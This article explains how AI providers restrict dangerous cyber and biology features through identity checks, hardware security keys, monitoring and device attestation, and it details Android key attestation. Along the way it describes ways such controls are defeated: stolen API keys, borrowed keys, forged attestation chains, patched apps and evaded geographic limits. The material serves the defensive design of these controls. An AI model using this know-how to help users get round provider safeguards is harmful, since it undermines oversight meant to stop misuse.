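# Device and operating-system identity checks as a control on access to dangerous AI capabilities

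## Identity checks, device checks and restricted AI features

Device and operating-system identity checks use information from the user's own phone or computer to decide who may use an online service. The machine may send a signed statement about the software it runs, the operating system may pass on a fact about the owner, such as an age bracket, or an app may present a digital identity document. These checks matter for artificial intelligence because the companies that run the most capable AI models now restrict some of those models' capabilities to people and organisations they have approved.

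A provider is a company that runs an AI model and decides who may use it. A restricted AI feature is a model, or a mode with fewer refusals, that a provider opens only to approved users because it could help cause serious harm. Before approving anyone, the provider carries out a know-your-customer (KYC) check to establish who the customer is and whether it may serve them. The practice comes from finance. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, explains that banks gather information about who uses their services and for what purpose, to reduce financial crime.

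### Why the provider needs to know who is asking

Cyberattack work is the main case. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner did not intend. A defender runs an exploit against a test copy of the program to learn whether a reported flaw is real and how soon to fix it, while an attacker runs the same exploit to break in. Both can send a model the same request, word for word, so a filter that reads only the request cannot tell them apart. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes safeguards that are both strong and precise as a major challenge for this reason. OpenAI, in an announcement that TechRound quotes, argued that the risk depends on the user and the trust signals around them as well as on the model.

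OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often the company's models complete advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has further training and is available only to approved customers, completed 95.0%. The test measures compliance, and the gap in skill is much smaller. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw in the browser component V8 into a full exploit, the general model did best under the standard limits. Much of the dangerous ability is therefore already in the general model, and its refusals are the main barrier to the public using that ability for these requests.

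OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could combine the flaws to corrupt memory and escape one of V8's protective barriers. The researchers told Google, which issued a fix. A criminal who found the same flaws would have had a large part of what they needed to attack Chrome's users.

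Much security work needs no identity check. Anyone may use Anthropic's general models to review code, patch known problems or look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. A provider can also offer a powerful model's results without giving access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) attributes the greatest risk to direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model, and a much lower risk to products that return only a patch or an alert. Controlling access is harder for professionals who need to steer the model. For them, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed a filter that blocks requests such as writing exploits for most users but lets a smaller set of authenticated researchers make them while the provider monitors the use. Providers have since adopted this arrangement in outline.

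Biology raises the same difficulty, because legitimate research can resemble work on a weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and that the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August 2026 it redrew the filter and cut these diversions by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, because in those fields it is hard to tell from the text whether a request is for a treatment or a weapon. *BioTIER* (July 2026), a benchmark of which biological requests models refuse, found no systematic use of user verification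 for AI biosecurity and recommends opening part of this material to verified scientists under institutional oversight. Anthropic now runs a verification programme for life scientists, and OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe themselves and their intended uses.

### Five questions in one approval

To open a restricted feature safely, somebody has to answer five questions. Each has its own term:

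- Who is this person? (identity proofing)
- May this person use this feature? (eligibility decision)
- Is the same person here now? (authentication)
- Is the device sound? (device attestation)
- Can anyone trace misuse and stop it? (tracing)

Company announcements tend to group these controls differently. OpenAI lists identity verification, account security, monitoring, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations as its controls on cyber access. These cover proofing, authentication, tracing and eligibility, but not the state of the customer's computer.

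One case shows how much the five differ. A freelance security tester takes part in a bug bounty, in which a software company pays outsiders who report flaws in its products. Another researcher has published an exploit for last year's version of the company's software. The tester wants a model to validate the exploit by checking whether it still works on the current version.

**Identity proofing** comes first and normally happens once. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the country's standard guidelines on digital identity. Its *Glossary* splits the process into validation, which confirms that the evidence is authentic and accurate, and verification, which confirms that the applicant is its true owner. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) asks individual applicants for a physical passport, driving licence or similar card, and may also ask for a live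 selfie. The document is used for validation and the selfie for verification. If both succeed, the provider can trust the applicant's name, but it still doesn't know whether the applicant is a tester or a thief, because either could hold a genuine passport.

**The eligibility decision** is whether an identified person or organisation may use a given restricted feature. It depends on facts that a passport does not contain. BlueDot Impact contrasts an unknown entity in North Korea with a genuine security firm that looks for holes in a bank's defences to fix them. For organisations, Anthropic weighs the nature of the work, the legal environment, the risk that the capability leaks to others, and the customers the work ultimately serves.

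A freelance tester's access depends on the provider and the job, as well as on the tester's identity. Anthropic lets approved individuals validate vulnerabilities and allows independent bug bounty work, but it reserves exploit development for organisations and requires separate approval for client work. OpenAI restricts exploit validation to an access level that individuals cannot apply for. Both companies also expect testers to have permission from the owner of each system they test.

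**Authentication** happens at each login. NIST defines it as proof that a claimant possesses and controls the authenticators, such as a password or a cryptographic key, that belong to an account. The provider must still infer that the person using the tester's key is the tester. To make that inference safer, OpenAI requires individuals with reduced cyber refusals to register at least one physical security key, which is harder for a thief to copy remotely than a password. But if the tester lends a colleague the key and its PIN, the colleague can log in without the provider knowing.

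**Device attestation** is a signed statement, rooted in a device's hardware, about the device and the software it runs. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the internet's main standards body, describes an architecture in which a device produces evidence about itself, a verifier assesses that evidence, and a relying party, the service that depends on the result, makes its own decision. In one of its examples, a bank's system refuses to deal with another system that is not known to be in a good state.

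If malware infects the tester's laptop, an intruder can send requests through the open session even though the passport was genuine, the tester is eligible and the security key is in the right hands. Attestation might reveal that someone had altered the operating system, but it can miss malware that leaves the measured software unchanged. Organisations that want Anthropic's higher levels of cyber access must "attest" that staff work on machines the organisation controls, but this means giving their own assurance, without signed evidence from the hardware. Anthropic's list of security controls has no device requirement for the level open to individuals.

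Device attestation by itself gives no information about the person using the device. A criminal can buy a new laptop, install every update and leave the security settings alone, and the laptop will pass. An honest tester may well fail, since testers often run modified systems. Attestation can, however, help confirm identity at login. With a physical security key or a phone's fingerprint reader, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, the device checks the fingerprint or PIN and the server never receives it. Attestation can provide assurance that the device performs this check properly, which gives the server better evidence that the account holder is back. The holder's name and profession still have to come from somewhere else.

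**Tracing** means noticing misuse after access is granted, connecting it to an account and a person, and cutting off access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that identification and use-case checks are not expected to prevent all misuse, so tracing is necessary. Anthropic requires its approved cyber users to accept data retention for this purpose, with exceptions for some organisations, and reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access. If requests from the tester's account shifted overnight from the bounty program to a hospital's network, a stored record would let the provider spot the change and suspend the account. *Asymmetry by Design* also argues for monitoring, to catch the abuse of stolen credentials.

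Tracing depends on two conditions. First, the provider must be able to see how its model is used. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI can see less about the user and their purpose when customers reach its models through another company's platform. Second, the provider must be able to link an account to a person, or a banned user can open a new account. A provider can act on what it traces without being certain of the user's motive. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, drawing on the New York Times, describes users who had got round Anthropic's geographic limits and obscured the purpose of their work. Anthropic blocked them for that pattern of behaviour, without knowing whether they meant to make a weapon.

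### Three designs

Each provider currently answers most of these questions alone. Under this per-provider check, the tester shows a passport to Anthropic or its vendor, then repeats the procedure at OpenAI.

The alternatives rely on checks made elsewhere. NIST (2025) covers the general technique as federation, the passing of identity and login information between separate systems. In one alternative, the provider would rely on a platform signal, a statement about the user that an operating system or app store passes to an app. The signal comes from a platform vendor, a company such as Apple, Google or Microsoft that controls an operating system and the keys by which others recognise its devices. The tester would pass the vendor's checks once, and each AI app could then request the signal from the operating system. Age brackets are a familiar example of a platform signal, but a signal about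 security work would be new.

In the other alternative, the tester would keep a signed credential in a digital identity wallet, an app that stores credentials and shares selected facts from them. The issuer, which signs the credential, might be a government or a professional register. NIST already counts a mobile driving licence as identity evidence, as it does the plastic card.

| Question | Per-provider check | Operating-system signal | Wallet credential |
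|---|---|---|---|
| Who is this person? | Provider or its vendor | Platform vendor | Issuer |
| May this person use this feature? | Provider | Provider | Provider, perhaps with evidence from a professional register |
| Is the same person here now? | Provider, at login | Operating system, when the user unlocks the device | Wallet app, when the user approves the request |
| Is the device sound? | Usually nobody; some customers give a written assurance | Platform vendor, if it adds device attestation | Platform vendor, if the wallet uses device attestation |
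| Can anyone trace misuse and stop it? | Provider | Provider; the platform vendor could also block an account or device | Provider; the issuer could also revoke the credential |

The table lists who could answer each question, but not how reliable the answer would be. For instance, an operating system can confirm that somebody unlocked a phone, but if a family shares the phone, that may be anyone in the household. The eligibility row barely changes across the table. A register might certify that the tester holds a professional qualification, but somebody must still judge whether that qualification justifies help with this exploit against this target. The designs can also be combined. For example, a provider could accept a wallet credential instead of the passport scan and keep its own login and monitoring.

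It is still unclear whether each provider should keep doing its own KYC checks for restricted AI features or rely on the user's device, operating system or digital identity wallet instead, and whether the same choice suits every row. That depends on how much restricted use passes through devices that a platform vendor can recognise, how much an attacker must spend to fake or borrow each check result, and how much the arrangement reveals about an honest tester. It also depends on how much power to shut people out the arrangement would give the few companies and governments whose signatures everyone else accepts.

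## How AI companies check their own users

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide for themselves who may use their restricted cyber features, and both rebuilt their rules during 2026 as their models improved. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* described an early version of its scheme, which combined vetted access with automated monitoring for suspicious activity. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, reported in August that the scheme, now called Daybreak, had two tiers. Anthropic ran two programmes at once for six months. Project Glasswing let organisations that secure critical software use Claude Mythos, the company's most capable models for cyber work, while the original Cyber Verification Program reduced the blocks on its other models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced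 on 6 October that a single programme with three tiers would replace both.

Much defensive work now depends on these decisions. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. A check that turns away honest teams or delays them for weeks leaves such flaws for attackers to find.

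### Passport, selfie and company record

Anthropic's check starts in its Verification Portal, where an applicant signs in and chooses to verify as an individual or a business. A freelance tester who wants a model to validate an exploit would take the individual route, which leads only to the lowest tier.

Anthropic hires Persona Identities to run the identity proofing. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the tester needs the physical document and a phone with a camera, because the process may include a live selfie. Photocopies, scans, screenshots, photographs of photographs, student cards and temporary paper IDs are not accepted. A blurred picture can cause an honest applicant to fail, but the applicant can try again and, if the further attempts also fail, fill in a help form. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view the records on Persona's platform when it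 needs to, for example to review an appeal.

Someone who applies on behalf of a business shows the same kind of document and gives the organisation's legal name, address and registration number. Only an owner or administrator of the company's account may submit the application. Anthropic asks for the name, lead and approximate headcount of a company's in-house testing team, and the company's administrator adds the members later. Anthropic therefore checks the company and the person who applied, and relies on the company to know its own staff.

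OpenAI's procedure is similar. Under *API Organization Verification*, an individual shows an original government document from a supported country and, if asked, takes a selfie. A business may have to supply a tax or registration number, official documents and proof that the applicant can act for it. OpenAI may compare these with public registers and screen the business for compliance risks. One person may verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for a banned user to return with the same passport. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* traces OpenAI's use of government documents to an April 2025 announcement.

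OpenAI also uses Persona to check members of its cyber programme, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A tester who wants both companies' restricted features may show Persona the same passport twice, because neither company's rules let applicants use a result from elsewhere.

Anthropic does not accept digital or mobile IDs, and OpenAI does not accept mobile driving licences or digital ID cards. A wallet credential therefore cannot currently replace the passport scan at either company, although NIST accepts a mobile driving licence as identity evidence. Neither company gives a reason, but a likely one is that the process is built around a camera. A picture of a licence on a phone screen is about as easy to fake as a screenshot, and a photograph does not capture the issuer's digital signature, which is the real advantage of a mobile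 licence. To use that signature, Persona or the provider would have to receive the signed data directly and check it.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Once Anthropic knows who the applicant is, it decides what they may do. The rules in force in December 2026 are as follows.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
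| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for review | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers give access to the same models, including the latest Mythos, but Anthropic's filters allow different work in each. The freelance tester, who has Defense Access, may validate last year's exploit but not write a new one. Anthropic prohibits some activity in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Approval for cyber work does not change the filters on biology.

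Higher tiers require more evidence. For Defense Access, applicants complete the identity check, describe their security work and accept the terms, and organisations also declare certain security controls. Anthropic advises adding links that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. These links speed up the review, but Anthropic lists no mandatory proof of profession for this tier. A real passport and a believable description may therefore go far towards getting a lone applicant approved, and a two-day review target leaves little time for further checks.

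The proof required for Red Team Access depends on the kind of organisation. A security testing firm must have, in its own name, an accreditation from a body such as CREST, full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, advertise its testing services publicly, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and show a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house team must show that the company runs a serious security programme, for instance through an ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show the team's skill through certificates,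 public research or a redacted test report.

Other people created most of this evidence, and a front company would need time and money to obtain it. A patient criminal could meet the registration rule just by waiting a year, but would find it much harder to arrange two certified testers and a genuine client. Someone who takes over an established firm from inside, however, inherits all of this evidence.

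Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorised to test systems of this kind, and list what they cannot accomplish with Red Team Access. A company does not qualify just because it runs a power grid. At this level, Anthropic reviews every organisation in depth in collaboration with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into the tier without new approval for current models. Anthropic has not said what officials check or whether they can veto an applicant, which matters most to foreign companies.

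Some honest organisations may fail for reasons unrelated to their competence. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that the capability will be passed on. An applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier receives that tier during the review, and anyone refused may apply again after seven days.

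After a company is approved, an administrator usually still has to turn on the access by assigning it to a role or to a workspace, which is a separate part of the company's account with its own users and settings. For the two upper tiers, the Console, Anthropic's control panel for developers, counts the seats in use. Every administrator counts as a seat, and a company that exceeds its seat limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

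A firm must submit a further application to use the model in work for clients. In one approved arrangement, the firm's own staff operate the model and review the results, and the client receives only finished work such as a report. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves, because it could not vet those customers as it vets the firm.

### OpenAI's Blue and Red

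OpenAI divides access by model as well as by task. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis, code review and checking that a patch works. It reduces refusals on several general models, including GPT-6 Sol, but its members face the same safeguards as the public on the newest ones, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Daybreak Red reduces refusals on those too and adds the specially trained GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a more capable successor on 5 November, which even organisations with Red access need separate approval to use.

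Individuals must be at least 18 and may apply only for Blue. OpenAI says that some individuals have Red access as an exception, but nobody can apply for an exception. The freelance tester is therefore limited to the lowest level at both companies. At that level, Anthropic would give the tester its Mythos models, while OpenAI would give fewer refusals on somewhat older models.

An organisation applies inside OpenAI's product, and an administrator must approve and submit the form. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities, the defensive work it plans and the account it expects to use, along with information to establish trust. Approval through the programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model, also counts for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI's guidance doesn't list accepted certificates and registers, as Anthropic's does,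 or give a target time for review, so it is harder for outsiders to judge how much proof OpenAI requires.

Reduced refusals stay off by default after approval. An owner of the company's account enables them for chosen people or projects, and the user then turns them on for a request. This guards against the model accidentally answering an approved employee's ordinary question under looser rules. Members may use Daybreak only for internal work, and may not resell it or build it into a customer-facing product.

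### What the security key adds

A criminal who cannot pass the identity check can still try to take over the account of someone who has passed it. OpenAI requires individuals to use a security key, which is meant to prevent this.

The security key holds a passkey, which is a pair of cryptographic keys. The website keeps the public key, and the user's device keeps the private key and uses it to sign a fresh challenge at each login. The browser ties the signature to the genuine site's address, so a fake login page collects nothing a thief could reuse. But many passkeys are stored in a password manager or phone account that copies them between machines, and whoever takes over that account may obtain the passkey as well. A hardware-backed passkey never leaves the security key, so a thief has to steal the physical key.

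OpenAI introduced this rule in stages. In April, its *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) described an optional setting that turns off password login, removes account recovery by email or text message, and shortens login sessions. The setting accepted software passkeys. OpenAI made it compulsory from 1 June for individuals who used its most capable and permissive cyber models. From 1 September, individual members also needed a hardware-backed passkey. Yubico (2026), which makes such keys, confirmed that date. Existing members had until 1 October, according to OpenAI's help pages. Members who do not comply keep ChatGPT but fall back to the default models (FIDO Alliance, *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*).

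According to OpenAI, an individual must have a paid plan, Advanced Account Security and a registered security key before the identity check can start. If the member later removes the last qualifying key or turns off Advanced Account Security, OpenAI can withdraw approval, and the member has to verify their identity again. The rule makes sense because, without the protected login, OpenAI can no longer assume that the person using the account is the one who passed the identity check.

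OpenAI verifies that the security key is physical by checking signed information about its model, which the key provides during registration through the attestation feature of the web's login standard. Passkeys stored on a phone or computer fail this check, as do two TrustKey models, the T110 and T120. This is a small case of device attestation already in use in a restricted AI programme. OpenAI learns what kind of key the tester has, but nothing about the laptop they plug it into.

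The stricter login can also lock out honest users. A user who loses a key can sign in with another registered key, or use a saved recovery key and then wait 48 hours. OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass these rules, so a user who loses every login method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently.

### Which controls reach the device

A security key protects a person who logs in, but much security work runs unattended, such as when a company's software sends thousands of requests overnight. Such software has usually identified itself with an API key, a long string of characters that works from any machine it is copied to. Someone who steals an API key can bypass the protected login.

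Anthropic is phasing these keys out. In Defense Access, API keys may last no longer than seven days, and from 15 December 2026 the tier will allow none. Anthropic recommends that customers move to Workload Identity Federation, which gives the customer's software a short-lived credential after it proves its identity through a system the customer already runs. Anthropic's instructions for the higher tiers conflict. The application asks organisations to declare that they replace API keys every seven days, but the set-up steps require them to turn the keys off. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI still allows API keys, but only from network addresses on an approved list, so a key copied to an outsider's machine should fail.

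The two companies' controls differ in how closely they are tied to the device, and in whether the provider checks them or accepts the customer's statement about them.

| Control | Who must have it | How the provider knows |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security key | Individual Daybreak members | OpenAI checks the key's signed model information |
| Phishing-resistant login | Anthropic's upper two tiers, and Defense Access from 15 December; organisations with OpenAI's trusted access | The customer declares it |
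| Short-lived API keys, or none | All Anthropic tiers | The Console keeps a workspace inactive until its settings comply |
| Limit on the number of users | Anthropic's upper two tiers | The Console counts the seats |
| Approved network address | Organisations using GPT-6 Cyber through the API | OpenAI compares the address with its list |
| Background checks on staff | Anthropic's upper two tiers | The customer declares it |
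| Devices that the organisation controls | Anthropic's upper two tiers | The customer declares it |
| Managed devices with malware protection | Specialized Access | The customer declares it |

Both companies check what is visible from their own servers, such as the type of key, the account's settings or the address a request comes from. They accept the customer's word for almost everything on the customer's side of the connection, including the laptop. If the laptop is managed, meaning that the customer's IT department configures and supervises it remotely, the customer can easily see whether it has malware protection. Anthropic can see this only if the device or the management software sends it evidence.

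A false declaration still puts the organisation's access at risk, and a large bank or testing firm also risks its reputation. Declarations are weakest when the customer is honest but mistaken, for example when a contractor works from a home computer that lacks the declared control and that the IT department has never seen.

Biometric Update reports that OpenAI's checks on individuals include "device health" among other trust signals, but neither that article nor OpenAI's help pages explain what OpenAI measures. The troubleshooting advice for individual members covers their plan, security settings, hardware keys and identity status, but not the condition of their computer. The term may refer to technical details that the identity-check software collects about the phone or browser in use, which would help to spot fraudulent applicants but would not protect later sessions.

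### Letting research institutions vouch

Both companies collect evidence about the applicant and judge it themselves. Under *Know Your Scientist*, a proposal for biology by Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), the institution where the applicant works would do much of the judging. Filtering software can compare a designed protein with known pathogens, but a truly new design resembles none of them, and nobody can reliably predict from a sequence whether it will be toxic. Feldman, Feldman and Anton conclude that a provider should consider whether it trusts the user as well as whether the output looks dangerous.

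Under the scheme, a scientist applies to use a biological design tool through a university, company laboratory or other research institution. The institution confirms the scientist's identity, checks government sanctions lists, and vouches for the proposed use. The provider keeps a list of institutions it trusts and sets stricter requirements for them when the model is more dangerous. An unaffiliated researcher would need an institution to sponsor them.

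The provider itself screens outputs and monitors each user's behaviour over time. In the paper's example, two people receive outputs that resemble parts of a virus. One has declared work on influenza vaccines, so a reviewer confirms the purpose and access continues. The other has declared a study of mitochondrial genomes, which doesn't match the outputs, so the case gets closer review. When a user's accumulated warning signs pass a threshold, a human decides whether to suspend the account.

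Feldman and colleagues would let providers cut off an entire institution that repeatedly vouched for bad users. A university would then have a reason to look closely at a request from a scientist it barely knows. Anthropic already accepts evidence from outside bodies, but CREST, for example, risks nothing if a testing firm it accredited misuses Claude.

*Know Your Scientist* models its scheme on the anti-money-laundering rules that banks follow, which combine an initial identity check with later monitoring. It cites the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, as an example of institutions controlling access under government rules. Federal law determines which agents the program covers and who may not handle them, while each laboratory names a responsible official and controls daily access. The program is stricter than the proposal because the Department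 of Justice also takes part in a security assessment of individuals. The voluntary version of the proposal has no such step, but the paper keeps federal vetting of individuals as an option for the riskiest models.

They concede that their scheme cannot cover models that people run on their own machines, and that a state could set up a front institution or a genuine scientist could misuse real credentials. Their claim that the extra burden on researchers would be minimal is untested. It assumes that existing university approvals extend easily to software, but a committee that knows how to assess a laboratory may not know how to assess a request to use a design model.

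Vouching also works better for biology than for cyber work. The paper argues that a protein design has little practical effect until someone tests it in a laboratory, and that most people with laboratories already belong to an institution. An exploit needs no laboratory, and many people who find software flaws work alone. Requiring every bug bounty hunter to find a sponsor would shut out people whom both Anthropic and OpenAI now admit.

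OpenAI's existing biology programme takes applications from organisations, but it does not make them formally answerable for each scientist, which *Know Your Scientist* would do.

### Should each provider keep its own check?

Providers have good reasons to decide eligibility themselves. They know what their own models can do, and that changes quickly. OpenAI could require a new approval the day it released GPT-6 Cyber. A general credential issued before that model existed could certify that someone does security work, but could not settle whether they should use the model.

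Unlike passport offices or phone makers, AI providers can also see users' requests. Anthropic treats this visibility as a condition of access. Amazon's Bedrock platform does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations with an exemption from its data retention rules. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes members as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for models without the usual filters.

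A provider can also act quickly on its own. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. Some of those people had presumably done nothing wrong, and the company apologised for the disruption. But OpenAI could correct its own error, and the damage was limited to one company.

Context, monitoring and withdrawal would work just as well if the applicant's name came from a reliable source outside the company, without the provider or its vendor photographing a passport. The case for separate identity proofing is therefore much weaker than the case for separate eligibility decisions. Each repeated identity check also creates another record to protect. Even within Anthropic, approval does not carry over between an organisation's Claude account and its Console account.

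Separate checks also lead to different standards, and an attacker can choose the lowest. OpenAI requires a physical key from an individual before it reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic will let individuals use its Mythos models with ordinary multi-factor login until 15 December. After that it requires phishing-resistant login, which need not involve a separate physical key. But Anthropic is removing API keys that OpenAI still permits. It is hard to say which company's combination is safer, because neither publishes how many fraudulent applicants it has caught or missed. A common minimum standard would remove the weakest options without forcing the companies to share a database.

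Bans are harder to handle through standards alone. OpenAI's limit of one verified account per person can help keep a banned user out of OpenAI, but neither company's programme rules provide for warning the other. Feldman and colleagues propose a shared exclusion list, arguing that a ban deters little if the user can move to another provider, and that a company may hesitate to lose a customer to a rival. But the list would also spread mistakes. If OpenAI had reported the accounts affected by its verification fault, honest testers could have lost access at every provider. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to whoever runs the list, and without a fast appeals process, it could harm a freelancer more than the original error.

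## How a device proves what it is running

Anthropic and OpenAI rely on what a customer tells them for almost everything about the customer's laptops. Device attestation could replace some of those claims with signed evidence. An intruder who controls a laptop's operating system can change what that system reports, so the evidence has to come from hardware that the operating system cannot alter. The provider also needs a reason to trust that hardware.

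### Who produces the evidence and who judges it

In the architecture that Birkholz and colleagues describe, the device is called the attester, and a verifier judges its evidence on behalf of the relying party. The endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence.

Suppose Anthropic asked a security testing firm for evidence about a laptop instead of a declaration. The laptop would be the attester and Anthropic the relying party. A cloud service run by Microsoft could be the verifier, and the maker of the laptop's security chip would be the endorser. One company can hold several roles. Google, for example, vouches for the hardware in Android phones and offers to check their evidence.

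A device gathers much of this evidence while it starts. In a typical design, code that the manufacturer fixed in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. Measuring a program means computing its hash, a short value that changes if the program changes. The bootloader then measures the kernel, the core of the operating system, before starting it. An altered kernel cannot remove its own measurement, because an earlier layer has already recorded it. Nothing measures the first layer, so the verifier has to rely on the endorser to vouch for it.

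A provider can have a device's evidence checked in two ways. In the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and passes that result to the provider. In the background-check model, the device gives its evidence to the provider, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model spares the provider from handling raw evidence, which can contain identifying details, but the provider sees only what the verifier puts in the result.

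Evidence can also be out of date. An attacker could record a healthy laptop's evidence on Monday and send it from an infected laptop on Tuesday. To prevent this, the verifier sends an unpredictable number, called a nonce or challenge, and the device includes it in the evidence it signs. A matching number proves that the device signed the evidence after the verifier chose the number. But the measurements may still date from the last time the device started, which could be weeks earlier.

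### Android key attestation, step by step

The whole process is most visible on Android. Before version 7.0, a server could not reliably tell whether a phone kept a cryptographic key in secure hardware, because the phone's system software passed on whatever a lower layer reported. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, version 7.0 introduced key attestation to fix this. The secure hardware is either a Trusted Execution Environment, an isolated area of the phone's processor, or StrongBox, a more strongly protected module that also resists physical tampering.

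If an AI provider used key attestation in its Android app, the exchange would go as follows:

1. The provider's server sends the app a random challenge.
2. The app asks the phone's secure hardware to make a new pair of keys and hands over the challenge.
3. The hardware keeps the private key. It puts the public key in a certificate along with the challenge, a description of the key and the state of the phone, and signs the certificate with an attestation key.
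4. The app sends the server this certificate and the chain of certificates above it. Each one contains the public key that verifies the signature on the next, and the chain starts from a root certificate that belongs to Google.
5. The server checks the chain and then reads the fields.

| Field | What the server looks for |
|---|---|
| Challenge | The random value that it sent |
| Security level | Trusted Execution Environment or StrongBox; a value of "software" proves little |
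| Boot state | "Verified", if the provider insists on the manufacturer's own system |
| Lock state | A locked bootloader, which loads only software with an accepted signature |
| Patch level | A recent month, such as 202611 for November 2026 |
| App identity | The app's name and version, and a hash of its developer's signing certificate |
| User authentication | Whether the key works only after a fingerprint or screen-lock code |

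The boot state has four values. "Verified" means the phone's system software passed a check against a key the manufacturer installed in the factory. "Self-signed" means the software passed against a key the owner installed, as on some phones with an alternative operating system. "Unverified" means the owner has unlocked the bootloader, so anyone holding the phone could have changed the software. "Failed" means the software did not pass the check, and the server should then ignore the other boot fields.

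The secure hardware relies on the operating system to identify the app that asked for the key, so the app identity field is only as trustworthy as the boot state reported with it. When the boot state is sound, the field defeats a common attack in which someone removes a genuine app's safety checks and distributes the altered copy. The attacker cannot sign the copy with the original developer's key, so the hash doesn't match. A-SIT Plus' *Threat Models and Risks* applies this reasoning to a public project for patching an Austrian government identity app. The patches can disable checks inside the app, but a server that enforces hardware attestation would still reject the altered copy.

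### Checking Google's signature

The fields can be trusted only if the signatures in the certificate chain are valid. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to check the chain on a separate server, since a compromised phone could approve its own certificates. The server confirms that each certificate signs the next and that the root is one of Google's. Google makes no claim about the hardware if the chain has any other root. Some older phones produce a similar-looking certificate in software, using a signing key that appears in Android's public source code, so anyone can forge one.

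A more subtle forgery starts with a genuine phone. Its owner creates a properly attested key, then uses it to sign another certificate containing a false description of a second key on another machine. Every signature in the longer chain is valid, so the server reads only the description nearest the root, which is the only one guaranteed to have come from the secure hardware.

The server then checks each certificate against Google's revocation list, which records the serial number of every withdrawn or suspended certificate. If an attestation key leaks, whoever has it can sign false evidence that passes every other test. Google usually revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak, but may take longer if many phones are affected. A provider that skips this step, or uses an old copy of the list, will keep accepting the forgeries.

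Google is also replacing the type of attestation key that leaks, which phones used to receive in the factory. Newer phones use Remote Key Provisioning, in which Google's servers issue short-lived certificates after the phone leaves the factory. Phones that launch with Android 16 use only this method. Google can revoke a single phone's certificates. The certificates can also contain a rough count of how many certificates the phone has received in the past 30 days. A count that is orders of magnitude above average may mean that the phone is producing evidence on behalf of other machines.

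Google began signing attestation chains with a new root certificate on 1 February 2026, and phones with Remote Key Provisioning were to use it exclusively by 10 April. Older phones cannot replace their factory keys and still depend on the old root, so servers must trust both. A provider that ignored the change would have begun refusing the newest phones while still accepting old ones. Any service that relies on attestation must do this kind of maintenance on the platform vendor's timetable.

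### Google's ready-made verdicts

Most developers would rather not parse certificates, and Google's Play Integrity service lets them leave verification to Google. The app gets a token and sends it to the developer's server, which receives a verdict about the app, the device and the user's Google Play account.

The device part of the verdict uses three labels, which Google's *Integrity verdicts* defines. On Android 13 and later, they mean:

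- *Basic*: the check ran on a physical device whose attestation root comes from Google. The bootloader may be unlocked and the system may be uncertified.
- *Device*: the device is a genuine, certified model with a locked bootloader and an official system image.
- *Strong*: the device meets the previous standard and has had security updates for all parts of its system within the last year.

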